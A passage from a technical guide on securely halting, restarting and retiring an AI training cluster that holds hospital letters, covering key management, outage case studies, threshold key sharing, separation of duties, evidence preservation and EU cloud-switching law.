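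Outsiders have tried to work out which cryptographic methods are affected. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) compares the methods that the US National Security Agency (NSA) now discourages with those it still accepts, and concludes that the problem probably lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, a form of public-key cryptography that many internet connections use to agree on a shared key. It suggests that RSA might be adequate for now. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that RSA is unaffected. But according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

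The evidence is suggestive for elliptic curves and contradictory for RSA, and AES is probably not involved. The agencies and the companies all recommend moving faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes that move as replacing digital signatures and methods for establishing keys. Replacing those would not fix a weakness in the cipher that encrypts a disk.

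### Recorded keys and old connections

A weakness in elliptic curves could still undo a cryptographic erase. When a node starts up, the key management service sends it the data key over the network. If that connection relies on a 256-bit curve, an intruder can record the traffic now and decrypt it once an attack on the curve becomes practical. The recording contains a copy of the data key that the operator doesn't know about and can't destroy. The intruder would also need the disk or a copy of its ciphertext, but second-hand disks are easy to buy.

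Valsorda quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. He advises using ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, on every connection. In the running example, the links between the nodes and the key management service should be among the first to switch, because they carry the keys to every local disk. Any RSA or elliptic-curve key that protects crash dumps or backups should be replaced next.

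Changing the connection doesn't protect keys that someone recorded earlier. After the switch, the operator should give each disk a new data key, erase the cache and refill it. That is much easier during a shutdown than in the middle of a run.

In November, Anthropic released a quantum attack on some problems involving module lattices, the mathematical structures behind the post-quantum standard ML-KEM. Cryptographers who examined it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that it would need vastly more computation against the current post-quantum standards than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. They expect the attack to improve, and they recommend choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that schemes are easy to replace.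 NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST's October transition report deprecated RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030. Soghoian reports that NIST announced on December 3 that it would soon bring that deadline forward. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems off these algorithms in the first half of 2027, and critical ones earlier.

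An operator retiring a cluster can avoid most of this uncertainty by removing the ciphertext as well. After destroying the keys, it can run each drive's block-erase command before the drive leaves the building. If a drive has no such command, overwriting it still removes most of the ciphertext. In rented storage, the customer should delete the encrypted files as well as the key. The provider's backups may keep copies for some time afterward, and only encryption protects the data in those copies until they expire.

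## Problems at restart: Google, Facebook and CloudNordic

An operator that plans to restart a cluster needs keys that survive the shutdown and that it can reach while much of its own network may still be down. Google and Facebook have each struggled to repair an outage because their own security measures hindered the work. CloudNordic, a Danish hosting company, connected servers too freely during a move and lost most of its customers' data. None of these incidents involved an AI cluster, but training clusters depend on the same kinds of login system, key hardware and management network.

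### Google's smart cards

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google's internal password manager failed on September 27, 2012. Google had announced a new password for the guest WiFi on its commuter buses that day, and thousands of employees went to look it up. The password manager was built for a small group of administrators and could not handle the traffic. The main copy stopped responding, the traffic moved to the second copy, and that failed too. The engineer on call tried to restart the service but had no experience doing so, because it had not had an outage in five years.

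Restarting the password manager required a smart card for a hardware security module, and Google kept these cards in safes. According to commenters on the technology forum Hacker News, the combination to a safe was stored in the failed password manager. Their discussion quotes parts of the book's account of what followed. A colleague in California had memorised the combination to the safe there, but the card inside produced an error. In Australia, engineers took an hour to drill their safe open, and their cards produced the same error. The team needed another hour to realise that the card was in the wrong way round and that the green light on the reader did not mean it was inserted correctly.

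Nothing was wrong with the cards or the keys. Keeping cards on two continents didn't help much, because engineers in both places made the same mistake with the card reader.

The running example could easily contain a similar loop. After a power-off, the 128 nodes need the key management service to unlock their disks. The service may need a smart card kept in a safe, and the safe's combination may be in a password manager whose disk can only be unlocked by the same service. Nobody notices the loop while any part of it is running. To find such loops, an engineer can list what each system needs to start, then what those things need, and so on until every path ends at something that works without the network, such as a person with a metal key.

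### Facebook's locked data centres

On October 4, 2021, Facebook went offline for about seven hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* quotes the engineering report by Santosh Janardhan, the company's vice president of infrastructure. During maintenance, someone issued a command to measure the capacity of the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

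Facebook also lost its DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Engadget reports that this disabled many of the internal tools engineers normally use to find faults. The company had to send people to the data centres, and they lost time getting in. Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* quotes Janardhan as saying that the buildings are "hard to get into" and explains that the equipment is difficult to modify even for someone standing next to it. Communications of the ACM cites news reports that engineers could not enter at all, whereas Janardhan described only a delay.

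The barriers that caused the delay would also slow down a thief, so I don't think the delay shows that Facebook's physical security was excessive. In the running example, seven hours of downtime would waste 7,168 accelerator-hours, which is expensive, but nobody can undo a leak of hospital letters. Employees also couldn't use their Facebook-based security login during the outage, and that problem was more avoidable. A company's way of getting people in to repair the network should not depend on that network.

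Once the backbone was working, Facebook restored its services gradually, because a surge in power use and traffic might have caused more crashes. Google (2013) described a similar restart after an outage. During that outage, Google's security checks had rejected the repair, which was a return to an earlier configuration. Its engineers also turned off some monitoring systems that were triggering the bug. Turning off monitoring was reasonable for a software fault, but after a break-in it could hide an intruder who was still in the system.

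### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it allows access when something goes wrong, and fails closed if it refuses access. In the chapter on resilience in the same book, Google's engineers give the example of a server that can't load its list of authorised users, which would let everyone in if it failed open and nobody in if it failed closed. They advise each organisation to decide first what minimum level of security it will never give up, and then to make the services that provide it reliable.

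iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) explains that a fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, while a fail-secure lock stays locked. Most controlled doors restrict only entry, so people inside can leave at any time, including during a fire, even if the lock is fail-secure. The US National Institutes of Health's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) recommends fail-secure locks for most doors.

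For the room that holds the nodes, this usually means a door that stays locked from outside when the power is off but always opens from inside. Guards need a metal key so that engineers and firefighters can get in. If safety rules require a particular door to unlock, the disks should still stay locked, because locked disks don't stop anyone from leaving the room. A node that can't reach the key management service should wait.

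If the login system fails during a run, the operator still needs a way to halt the jobs, even at the risk that someone halts them unnecessarily and wastes computing time. Unlocking the cluster by mistake can expose every letter, so it makes sense to let one authorised person stop the cluster but require several to unlock it without the normal checks.

### Emergency access

Failing closed is tolerable only if authorised people can eventually get back in. Emergency access is a sealed, logged way into a system when the normal login is unavailable. Google's engineers write in the book's chapter on recovery that emergency access can't depend on single sign-on, the shared login that opens most of a company's systems, because that may be what has failed. Emergency access should have rules as strict as the normal ones, though it may be less convenient.

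A token that expires within an hour is good protection on an ordinary day, but the service that renews it may be down during an outage. An emergency credential therefore has to last longer than any outage the operator expects. If the operator issues a 30-day credential every 30 days, an outage could begin the day before the current one expires. Issuing a new one every 15 days guarantees that the latest has at least 15 days left.

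A long-lived credential is also more useful to a thief, so the operator should keep it offline in a sealed container, alert another team whenever anyone uses it, and replace it after each use. It should also give access to as little as possible. In the running example, staff need the emergency account to repair the network, the login system and the key management service, but not to read the letters.

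Google's engineers warn that confusion under stress can make emergency tools useless, and they recommend keeping emergency procedures close to everyday ones. A yearly drill, led by someone who did not write the instructions, would probably have revealed the problem with the card reader. The drill should also test every card. The summary of *Care and Feeding of HSMs* (Pelis, 2025), a security engineer's conference talk about running hardware security modules, mentions a smart card that someone had overwritten months before anyone needed it.

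### Splitting a key among several people

If a safe contains a complete wrapping key, one dishonest person with the combination can take it. Splitting the key in half between two people is a poor solution, because each person then knows half the key, and the whole key is lost if either half is lost.

Threshold sharing avoids both problems. The operator gives each of *n* people a share of the key. Any *k* of them can rebuild the key, but fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line.

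Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The operator picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The secret is the value at x = 0, and the shares are the values at 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

The first two people can now work backwards. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the value changes from 10 to 2, so the slope is −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third people find the same slope, 5 − 2 = 3, and go back two steps from x = 2 to get 2 − 6 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11.

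One person alone learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits a single share. The holder of the first share knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but a secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on for all 11 possible secrets. To require three people, the operator uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of *k* needs a polynomial of degree *k* − 1.

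Anyone could guess the secret in this example within 11 tries. Real schemes use numbers far too large to guess, such as 256-bit numbers for an AES-256 key.

When people combine their shares, they recreate the whole key, and whoever controls the computer they use could copy it. They should therefore combine the shares inside a hardware security module. Some modules have group approval built in. Entrust's *Access Control* describes one in which an operator distributes *N* smart cards and the module requires *K* of them to authorise recovery or replacement.

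### Choosing how many people to require

A higher *k* makes collusion harder but raises the chance that too few people will be available. The operator can tolerate *n* − *k* absences. The table assumes that each person has an 80% chance of being reachable in an emergency and a 1% chance of being willing to steal the key, independently of the others.

| People required | Chance that too few are reachable | Chance that enough are dishonest |
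|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 10% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.5% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring everyone is clearly a bad idea. On these assumptions, three of seven is a good choice for the running example.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the seven people are independent. If they share an office, one fire may make them all unreachable, and two who are close, like the twin brothers at Opexus, may act together. The operator should choose people from different teams and places. With four at one site and three at another, either site could restart the cluster alone, but three colleagues at one site could also steal the key. If theft seems a greater danger than losing a site, the operator can require at least one person from each.

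When someone with a share leaves, the operator can create new shares of the same key and destroy the old ones. Three former holders who kept copies of their old shares could still combine them, so the key itself needs replacing after several departures. To destroy the key for good, the operator only needs to destroy five of the seven shares, provided no copies exist, because the remaining two reveal nothing about the key.

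### CloudNordic's move

CloudNordic's case is the closest of the three to a cluster restart because it involved moving servers between data centres. The attack began at 4 a.m. on August 18, 2023, according to BornCity's *CloudNordic*. The attackers encrypted the disks of all the company's servers, as well as its primary and secondary backup systems, Datacenter Forum reports. CloudNordic's sister company, AzeroCloud, suffered the same attack.

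CloudNordic's explanation was only its "best estimate". It believed that some of the servers already carried a dormant infection before the move, despite firewalls and antivirus software. According to the companies' notice, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Danish Hosting Firms Lose All Customer Data in Ransomware Attack* (2023), staff connected servers from previously separate networks to the internal network used to manage every server. From there, the attackers got into the central administration and backup systems.

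TechTarget reports that most customers lost all the data they had stored with CloudNordic and that the company refused to pay the ransom. CloudNordic offered customers new, empty servers. Some customers could recover old email from copies on their own computers, using instructions in the notice that LowEndBox reproduced.

CloudNordic found no evidence that the attackers had copied any data. This is weak reassurance, because the attackers controlled the administration systems and had encrypted the disks where traces of copying might have been. They may have wanted only the ransom, but there isn't enough published evidence to be sure.

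For the customers, the result was much like a cryptographic erase, except that the attackers held the key. Encryption at rest would not have prevented it, since an intruder can encrypt data that is already encrypted. CloudNordic had two backup systems, and the attackers reached both. A training company in the same position could ask the hospitals for their letters again, but it could not get its checkpoints back from anyone. It should keep at least one recent checkpoint where no account on the management network can change or delete it.

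### Reconnecting the nodes

CloudNordic's servers had passed their antivirus checks, so a clean scan is not enough to let a node back onto the management network. After a move, or any period when nobody was watching the machines, the operator should first connect the nodes to a quarantine network that reaches only the tools for inspecting and reinstalling them.

Training nodes are fairly easy to reinstall because their local disks mostly hold copies. If investigators need evidence, the operator can leave the suspect nodes untouched and rebuild the others. Google also has each machine calculate a hash of every file, and compares the results centrally with a list of expected hashes. An infected machine could report false hashes, so the first check should run from a trusted operating system rather than the one on the disk.

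Next, someone should check the wiring by trying to reach the management and backup networks from each node's training connection. These attempts should fail. This test probably would have revealed CloudNordic's mistake, which a diagram of the intended network would not have shown.

The nodes can then rejoin in small groups. In the running example, the operator might start with eight nodes and give them invented letters, because one infected node with real data could leak the entire dataset. If nothing suspicious happens, the key management service can give that group the keys to the real data, and the next eight can follow.

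The backup may also contain the infection or a checkpoint that an intruder has altered, so the restore program should verify each file's signature before loading it. Google's engineers also warn that a restore can bring back data that should no longer exist. If one hospital withdrew its letters in May and the backup dates from April, the operator has to remove those letters again before training resumes.

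## Designing access and keys for a shutdown

The people who restart a cluster need to know which nodes to trust, which credentials still work and who can release the keys. These questions are much easier to settle before a shutdown than during one. In the running example, suppose the company owns its 128 nodes and wants one design that works for a halt, an emergency power-off and a retirement.

### Systems outside the cluster

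The halt system, the key management service and the gateway to the management controllers should run outside the cluster, on their own network and power supply. If they ran on the cluster's nodes, an intruder who controlled the nodes could block the order to stop them, and cutting the power would also shut down the service that unlocks the disks. OpenAI designed Control Room, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, to keep working when other systems fail.

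The management controllers need the most care, because permission to switch a node off often comes with much broader powers. Guo and Tomlinson note that a controller can also change startup settings, install firmware and control how a node boots. Someone with full access to a controller could restart a node with their own operating system. If the key management service checked only the node's identity, it might then send that system the key to 30 TB of hospital letters.

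The staff who halt the cluster shouldn't log in to the controllers. They can instead use a small gateway program that accepts only one command, to switch off a named node. Before releasing a key, the key management service should also check a signed record of the software a node started with.

### Separation of duties

Being able to stop the cluster should not give anyone access to its data. The company can divide the work among four roles, each held by different people.

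| Role | Can do alone | Can do only with a second person | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty operator | Stop jobs, block logins, disable keys, cut power | Cancel a halt | Read letters or checkpoints, change startup settings |
| Storage administrator | Disconnect storage, revoke tokens | Delete or export stored data | Use wrapping keys |
| Key custodian | Disable keys | Re-enable or destroy keys | Log in to nodes or storage |
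| Investigator | Make an encrypted evidence copy | Open the copy | Change logs |

One person can close access, because closing it is reversible, but reopening access or destroying anything requires two people. A duty operator who panics or has a grudge can waste computing time, but can't read sensitive data or permanently destroy it alone. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval for critical actions in an AI data centre, although their example is the release of a model.

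The key management service has to enforce the two-person rule itself. A custodian who can create accounts could approve their own request from a second account, so no custodian should be able to create accounts or change the rule. The company also needs enough custodians that two are likely to be reachable, such as five, any two of whom can act.

The limits on the storage administrator work only if the nodes encrypt data before sending it to storage. If the storage system encrypts and decrypts the files itself, its administrator can usually read them.

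### Keys on short leases

With a lease, a node's disk key has an expiry time, and the node must keep renewing the lease instead of fetching the key once at startup. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* describes how this works in Vault, the company's software for managing passwords and keys. Vault records how long each credential is valid and whether the holder can renew it, and can revoke it automatically when it expires. Because programs have to check in regularly, the logs also show which programs are still using which credentials.

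Suppose each lease lasts 15 minutes and the nodes renew every five. At 2 p.m. the duty operator sets the key management service to stop renewing leases. A node that renewed a moment earlier has a lease until 2:15. If the program that enforces the lease takes up to five minutes to act, the node may not lock its disk until 2:20. Every cooperating node therefore loses access within 20 minutes, and the average time to lose access is about 15 minutes.

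Renewals put little load on the service, which receives about one every 2.3 seconds from the 128 nodes. The main drawback is that the cluster depends on the service all the time. When the service fails, every node has at least ten minutes left on its lease, but a longer outage could stop training on all of them. A longer lease would allow more time for repairs but make every halt slower.

Leases are weaker for disk keys than for access tokens. When a token expires, the storage service refuses it, whatever the node does. No outside service controls a node's access to its own disk, so the node has to delete the key itself when the lease expires. A compromised node can ignore the expiry or send the 64-byte key to someone else beforehand. At 10 gigabits per second, it could also send out about 1.5 TB of letters in 20 minutes.

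The operator should therefore disconnect a suspect node from the network at once, without waiting for its lease to expire. Before the node returns to service, its disk needs a new data key and a fresh copy of the cached letters. Each node should be able to lease only the key to its own disk, so that an intruder on one node can't collect the other 127 keys.

### A halt

In an ordinary halt, for example to fix a fault, nobody suspects an intruder and there is time to save the work.

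| Step | Who acts | If it fails | Adversary it mainly stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new jobs and logins | Duty operator | Disconnect the login nodes | Insider |
| 2. Revoke tokens and links, end open sessions | Storage administrator | Replace the storage account key | Remote intruder |
| 3. Save an encrypted checkpoint | Duty operator's script | Go back to the previous checkpoint | None, but it saves work |
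| 4. Capture evidence | Investigator | Isolate the node and leave it running | None directly, but it helps to trace an intruder or insider |
| 5. End the job and unmount storage | Storage administrator | Block the node at the storage servers | Remote intruder |
| 6. Clear accelerator and main memory | Duty operator's script | Keep the node out of service | The next user of the node |
| 7. Stop renewals and disable wrapping keys | Duty operator | Switch off any node that stays unlocked | Someone who takes the hardware |
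| 8. Record which copies remain and who can open them | Duty operator and a colleague | Do not restart until the list is complete | Insider |

The machines stay powered, so this sequence has no step for cutting the power, except to nodes that refuse to lock.

Step 2 would also stop the job from saving its checkpoint, so the storage administrator should first issue the job a new token. The token lasts a few minutes and lets the job add files to one folder but not read or replace anything there. The script then records a hash of the checkpoint outside the cluster.

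The investigator has to collect evidence before steps 5 and 6, which destroy much of it. They should choose a few nodes to copy, because the main and accelerator memory of all 128 nodes totals about 338 TB. Copying all of it at a combined 200 GB per second would take 28 minutes, longer than the leases last after renewals stop.

Investigators may need longer than that, so the nodes keep renewing until step 7. Someone could forget that step, so the halt order should set a deadline, perhaps four hours, after which renewals stop automatically. An investigator can ask for more time, but a custodian has to approve it. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) similarly advises considering whether a containment measure will stay in place for hours, two weeks or permanently.

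If the operator suspects an intruder or a misbehaving agent, the duty operator instead starts by disconnecting the cluster from outside networks and stops renewals immediately. NIST suggests that organisations consider automating some containment steps, such as halting an infected container, as long as people can also act by hand. Blocking logins and disconnecting networks are good candidates for automation because they are easy to undo.

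Nobody should save a new checkpoint from a job under suspicion, because an intruder may have altered the model. If checkpoints are a little over two hours apart, as on Lablup's cluster, going back to the previous one loses about an hour of training on average, or roughly 1,000 accelerator-hours. This is a small loss compared with continuing from untrusted weights.

### An emergency power-off

If thieves are forcing the door of the data centre, the duty operator may have only a minute or two and should use only the steps that don't depend on the nodes.

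The first command goes to the key management service, which stops renewals and disables all 128 wrapping keys. This happens first in case a node restarts automatically. Another command makes the storage servers refuse requests from the nodes, and then the gateway cuts the power. The cluster loses the work since its last checkpoint and any evidence that existed only in memory.

In a fire, the first step is to cut the power. Anyone in the building can do this with the emergency button, which gives them no access to data. Everyone then leaves, and the duty operator disables the keys from elsewhere, which is possible because the key management service is outside the cluster. If nobody disables the keys, the disks could unlock as soon as the power returns, so the service should require two custodians' approval to unlock more than eight nodes at a time.

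The controllers may also fail to switch off some nodes, and the controllers themselves keep running on standby power. An intruder who controls them could turn the nodes back on. Once the room is safe to enter, a technician should cut power to the racks, and guards should keep everyone else away while the data in memory fades. The guards record who entered and count the disks before anyone restarts the cluster.

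A thief who arrives after the shutdown finds locked disks. A remote intruder loses access to the nodes but keeps any data already copied. An insider whose account has not been revoked may still be able to reach object storage, so the storage administrator should revoke credentials as soon as the immediate danger has passed.

Destroying the keys in an emergency is rarely necessary. If the key management service is in another building, a thief who takes the nodes doesn't get the wrapping keys, and disabling those keys works as well as destroying them. Destruction is necessary when the company is about to lose control of the key service too. The company should write down in advance which two custodians can order the destruction and under what conditions.

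### Retirement

A retirement leaves time to check each step before taking the next. The company can spread the work over about six weeks.

| Week | Step | Who acts | If it fails | Adversary it mainly stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List every copy and its key, and check whether anyone must preserve it | Storage administrator and a lawyer | Postpone destroying the copies in doubt | None, but it protects evidence |
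| 2 | Stop new jobs, then copy the checkpoints and evidence worth keeping, and test the copies | Storage administrator and investigator | Keep the originals | None, but it prevents accidental loss |
| 3 | End the last jobs, close all logins and withdraw credentials | Duty operator and storage administrator | Replace the account keys | Insider, including former staff |
| 3 | Unmount storage, clear memory and disable the wrapping keys | Duty operator and storage administrator | Switch off the node | Remote intruder |
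| 5 | Destroy the wrapping keys | Two custodians | Overwrite or shred the disks | A later buyer of the disks |
| 6 | Erase and test every disk | Technician and a witness | Shred the disk on site | A later buyer of the disks |
| 6 | Cut the power and sign over the machines | Technician and the contractor | Let nothing leave the building | Thief or dishonest contractor |

The company waits two weeks before destroying the keys so that it can find any forgotten program that still needs them. The power stays on until the end because the disks need electricity to erase themselves. Destroying the keys counts as erasure only if the conditions for cryptographic erase are met.

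### Destroying data or preserving it

The lawyer in the first week has to balance two reasonable demands.

Deleting the data promptly gives intruders and insiders less time to steal it, while keeping an evidence copy gives them one more place to find it. The hospitals may have a contractual right to prompt deletion, and the company's good reasons for keeping patients' letters don't help the patients if the letters leak. Delay is also risky during an attack. NIST warns that if investigators leave an intruder in place to observe, the intruder could gain more access or break into other systems.

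On the other hand, the company can delete a preserved copy later, but it can't undo the destruction. A company that erases everything may never learn who took the letters or which patients to warn. Microsoft still can't explain how it lost its signing key, partly because it no longer has the logs. NIST cautions that a superficial search can lead investigators to underestimate an incident, which may then continue unnoticed elsewhere. Fast deletion can also help an insider hide wrongdoing, as Muneeb Akhter's alleged questions about clearing logs suggest.

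A court can overrule the company on this question, as one did with OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted it to stop deleting ChatGPT's output logs. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats* reports that at a hearing in January, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, suggested that users who heard about the case might delete chats to cover their tracks. She refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

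By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do this without a court order. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) then ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it. The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, writing that the order forced it to disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions of people. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, according to MediaPost.

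OpenAI's obligation to keep new logs ended on September 26, after about four and a half months, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep most of the logs it had already set aside, but not those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites, wherever the requests came from.

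The order covered output logs, not training data, and did not involve a shutdown, but it is relevant to a halted cluster because the logs of AI agents are much like chat logs. It also shows that a company needs a way to suspend automatic deletion for one category of data. Without one, the expiring crash dumps and scheduled key deletions in the running example would keep destroying evidence after a judge had told the company to stop. US companies have to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records once they expect a lawsuit, even without an order.

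Investigators can usually tell who opened what from access logs, key requests, file hashes and lists of running programs, so most investigations don't need the training text itself. The company can keep these records and delete the text. Copyright cases are an exception, because the question may be whether a particular text was in the training data. The company should then keep the disputed material and delete the rest on schedule, unless a court requires it to keep more.

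### An evidence copy with several custodians

When an investigation needs the contents of memory or a disk, the company can encrypt a copy so that no single person can open it. Each node under investigation creates a random key, encrypts its copy with that key, and then encrypts the key so that any two of three custodians can recover it together. The custodians could be the company's head of security, an outside law firm and someone the hospitals appoint, but they should not be the custodians of the cluster's own keys.

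This arrangement protects well against a dishonest investigator because one custodian can't open the copy alone. The company can also lose one custodian without losing the evidence, and the other two can still open the copy if a court demands the material. Once the copy is open, anyone who sees the letters could save them, so the custodians should open it only on an isolated machine that records the session.

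This protection is less effective against an intruder who was already on the node. The intruder can't open copies from other nodes, but may have planted false records before the investigator arrived. A hash would not reveal those records, because it only shows that nobody has changed the copy since it was made. Investigators should therefore compare the copy with logs stored outside the cluster.

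Like a crash dump, a copy of main memory usually contains the disk's data key. If the company destroyed only the wrapping key and then sold the disk, someone with that copy could still decrypt it. The technician therefore has to erase the disk itself, as in the sixth week of the retirement plan, or keep the disk until the custodians destroy the evidence.

The arrangement works worst when someone has a right to deletion. Suppose the company preserves a whole disk and one of the 20 hospitals then withdraws its letters. Nobody can remove those letters from the mixed tokenised files without altering the evidence. Encrypting the logs, memory and disk contents under separate keys helps, because the custodians can then destroy the disk copy and keep the logs.

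The compromise therefore works well for a few memory copies but poorly for the full dataset. Every evidence copy should have a review date. If it is no longer needed for an investigation or lawsuit by then, two custodians destroy its key.

### Leaving a provider

If the company rents its cluster, much of this depends on its contract. The European Union's Data Act sets minimum terms for customers who switch to another cloud provider or to their own machines. The provider can require at most two months' notice, and the move should normally take no more than 30 days. The customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. After that, the provider must fully erase the customer's exportable data if the switch succeeded.

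If the company gives notice on January 15, 2027, the notice period ends by March 15 and the move by April 14, so the retrieval period lasts until at least May 14. If the provider shows that a 30-day move is technically unfeasible, the move can take up to seven months and the whole process about ten. The customer can also extend the move once.

The retrieval period helps customers who forgot a file, but it also keeps the letters on the provider's systems for at least a month after the company has stopped using them. The provider has to keep security high throughout. The company can protect itself better by disabling its own wrapping keys as soon as it has tested the new copy.

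The Act allows the two sides to agree on a later erasure date, which helps if a court requires preservation. The contract should also cover a switch that fails, because erasure is guaranteed only if the switch succeeds. The contract should name the caches, console logs and backups that the provider must erase, since the two sides may disagree about whether these count as exportable data. A customer that doesn't want to move its data can ask the provider to erase it when the service ends.

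From January 12, 2027, providers can no longer charge for switching, including for qualifying transfers of data out of their systems. Customers may still have to pay ordinary service fees and their own migration costs (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). The ban doesn't apply to services that a provider has largely custom-built for one customer, but the rules on retrieval and erasure do. None of the switching rules apply to temporary test versions, so a trial cluster is a poor place to store real letters.

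Some of this may change. The Council of the EU announced in October that member states had agreed their position on a package of changes to EU data law, including the Data Act (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The package is not yet law, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal would exempt some older contracts for custom-made services from most switching rules, but not contracts for infrastructure such as rented servers. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, reports that the Council's text would give providers a clearer legal basis for early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. That could make it expensive to leave a long cluster lease early.

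### What a drill should measure

A drill should use fictional correspondence that contains a sentence found nowhere else. After the halt, the team searches the disks, memory, logs and crash files for that sentence and its tokenised form. Each unexpected copy reveals a location missing from the inventory.

The team should time every step from the first alert. In OpenAI's September incident, timing from the halt order would have missed most of the delay. The team should record when the last job stopped, when storage rejected the last old token, and when the last disk locked. The cluster fails the drill if one node never locks, even if the other 127 lock within 15 minutes, and an average can hide that failure.

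In some tests, staff should try to break the rules. A duty operator should try to read a letter, one custodian should try to destroy a test key, and one evidence custodian should try to open a copy alone. All three attempts should fail. Two evidence custodians should then try to open the copy together, and the team should record how long it took to reach them and whether the copy opened.

The organisers should also introduce an unannounced fault, such as a controller that doesn't respond or a node that ignores its lease. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends written response plans for stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and manipulated training data, any of which would make a good scenario. After the halt, the team should measure how long a safe restart takes and how much training was lost.

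A two-hour drill on the whole cluster uses 2,048 accelerator-hours, so most companies will hold one only once or twice a year. Ordinary crashes, which happened every two or three days on Lablup's cluster, can serve as tests between drills. After each crash, a script can check, using few resources, whether the accelerators were clear of data, the old tokens had stopped working and the disks had locked.
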